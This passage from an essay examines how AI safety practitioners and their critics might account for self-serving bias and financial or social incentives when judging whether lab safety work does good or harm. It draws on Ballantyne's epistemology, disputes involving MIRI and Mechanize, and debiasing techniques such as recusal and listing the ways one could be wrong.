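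A more promising approach is to identify something that tends to bias people and show that it affects the opponent. Ballantyne borrows the example of a father who thinks his son played best in a music contest. But the father might be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Critics therefore also have to look for what Ballantyne calls enlightening factors, which counteract the bias, and few people look for these in someone they disagree with. A fair critic of Carlsmith would mention his shares, but also that he had published many of his views on AI risk before joining Anthropic and listed the weaknesses in his own case.

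The remaining route is to reason that the other person is biased and I am not. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, which they call the bias blind spot. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. In one study that Ballantyne cites, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who agreed with it.

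Ballantyne compares someone who relies on introspection to a pilot at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning without her noticing, so she needs an oxygen detector and shouldn't trust her fuel calculation just because it seems right when she repeats it. The practitioner's equivalent would be a check that doesn't depend on their own sense of having been fair, such as an outside reanalysis or an estimate from before they joined. Ballantyne adds that clearly remembering a strong effort to be fair is no substitute for such a check, since the effort mainly makes people feel unbiased.

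A critic who accuses Ruth of bias must meet the same requirement. If the critic is under similar pressure, the accusation discredits both of them.

### The motives of critics

Critics of AI labs also earn money, make friends and build reputations through their views. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to speed up AI, wrote an essay criticising a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader suggested that the founders had a financial motive. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that they would probably lose this income if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low.

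Other participants answered that both men could earn similar sums elsewhere, whereas a Mechanize founder might become a billionaire. Yudkowsky said he was once given cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had also changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, he told a donor who had been paying for rapid AI development that alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s, he concluded that technical alignment work would not be finished in time.

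The change in 2001 is good evidence that he would risk a funder's support for his beliefs. But both changes made him more worried about AI, so they don't show that he would find it easy to announce that AI is safe. Bensinger has made a similar defence of MIRI. Its first large donor, Peter Thiel, liked it as a group of technological optimists and stopped giving when he found it too gloomy. Bensinger accepted that the incentives had since changed, and thought that by 2023 the effective altruism movement rewarded people for believing in a moderate risk of catastrophe.

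One of Mechanize's founders defended himself much as MIRI's staff did, by pointing out that he had argued publicly against fears about AI for years before he had a company to profit from. He also thought people's friends influenced such views far more than money did. A reader replied that people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves, so showing that a belief is unprofitable doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

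Someone argued that safety researchers' jobs and status depend entirely on the danger from AI being real. A critic replied that the argument works equally well against AI developers, whose profits and status depend on the danger seeming small. The argument therefore can't show which side is right.

These disputes were about how dangerous AI is, but critics who think safety research does harm can have similar motives. An organisation that raises money by opposing the labs would find it awkward to conclude that the labs' safety teams do good. Unpaid critics face pressure too. Ellen has argued in public that safety researchers should stay out of the labs, and a retraction would be embarrassing. Schwardmann's debaters moved towards the sides they were randomly assigned, so someone who has chosen a side and defended it for years may well find it hard to change their mind.

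If a practitioner says her work's effect is positive, a paid critic says it is negative, and both are equally likely to give the expected answer whatever the facts, their statements cancel out. A listener who started at 50% should stay at 50%. The listener can learn more from their arguments, or from a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, such as the critic naming a lab team whose work had done good or the practitioner naming a paper of hers that had done harm.

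Some motives are still stronger than others. A researcher at a frontier lab can make many times what a critic earns, and a critic who can easily find other work has less at stake. But as with disclosure, a listener who knows the size of a stake doesn't thereby know how much to discount the estimate.

### What practitioners should do with their own estimate

If Ruth accepts that she has good reason to distrust her estimate, she could move it towards even odds or towards outsiders' views, or leave it alone.

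A practitioner can reasonably leave an estimate undiscounted if it is far enough from break-even. In the earlier example, 12 slightly favourable choices made the ratio of benefit to harm look about 3.1 times as high as it was. If Ruth estimates that the benefit is ten times the harm, correcting for a bias of that size still leaves it at about three times. If she estimates that it is twice the harm, the same correction makes the harm look larger than the benefit. She should therefore work out how large a bias would change her answer and ask whether pressures like hers could produce it.

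A practitioner should disregard her own estimate of whether her work does good only if that estimate contains no information. She should then return to what she would believe without it, which may not be even odds. If she thinks most projects of this kind do harm, she should think hers probably does too. Her decision should also depend on how much good or harm the work could do. If it is equally likely to do one unit of good or three units of harm, she should expect it to do one unit of harm on average.

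Outsiders' views are a better guide, but only for some parts of the question. Suppose Ruth thinks her team's methods lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and its publications raise it by 0.4 points by helping rivals. Informed outsiders put these figures at 0.7 and 1.2. Ruth has watched the methods being tested, so she can keep her own estimate of their benefit. But she knows no more than outsiders about rivals, and she wants the harm from publishing to be small. If she moves halfway to the outsiders' estimate of that harm, her estimate of the net reduction in risk falls from 0.6 points to 0.2. If she adopts their figure completely, it falls to −0.2, which means her team's work raises the risk.

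So Ruth should discount her judgment most where she can't check it and has something to gain from it. Here, the size of the discount determines whether her work comes out as good or harmful, so she isn't well placed to choose it. Ballantyne points to the practice of recusal, in which a journal editor or head of department with a personal interest hands the decision to someone else. Ruth could do this for the one figure that decides the answer and keep responsibility for the rest.

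A practitioner should also report her estimate both before and after correcting for her own bias. Suppose her estimate was 80%, and she reports only the corrected figure of 65%. A listener who takes 65% for her original estimate may discount it again for the same bias, which penalizes her for having corrected it honestly.

### Considering the opposite

Practitioners can try one correction by themselves, a general technique that psychologists call "consider the opposite". In the exercise from the motorcyclist's lawsuit, participants listed the weak points of their own side before predicting the award. *Creating Convergence*, by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, found that this could reduce self-serving bias and help the two sides settle.

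Listing weaknesses helped those participants more than a warning about bias did. People who are told to be objective can feel that they already are, but they can't list a weakness without looking for one. The exercise therefore addresses the one-sided search for evidence that Kunda described.

Ballantyne reports a warning from psychologists that trying harder to consider the opposite can backfire, leaving people more convinced that they were right at first. One likely reason is that a long list of reasons they might be wrong is hard to complete, and people mistake the difficulty for a sign that the case against them is weak. Ruth would probably do better to write down the two or three most serious ways her work could do harm than to try to list ten.

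The lawsuit also made the exercise easier than it would be for Ruth, because both sides had the complete file and could find the weaknesses there. Some of the harm her work does may happen at rival labs, where she can't see it. She could ask a critic to supply an item for the list, though she should still write out the argument in her own words.

Training may also help. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report a field experiment in which such classes had some success. But the psychologists Ballantyne cites doubt that even trained colleagues can reliably correct their own biases. A student in a class also has much less to lose by changing an answer than Ruth does.

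Once Ruth has the list, she should roughly estimate the size of each item before she adds up the good and the harm. If she starts with the total, she will be tempted to choose sizes that add up to it.
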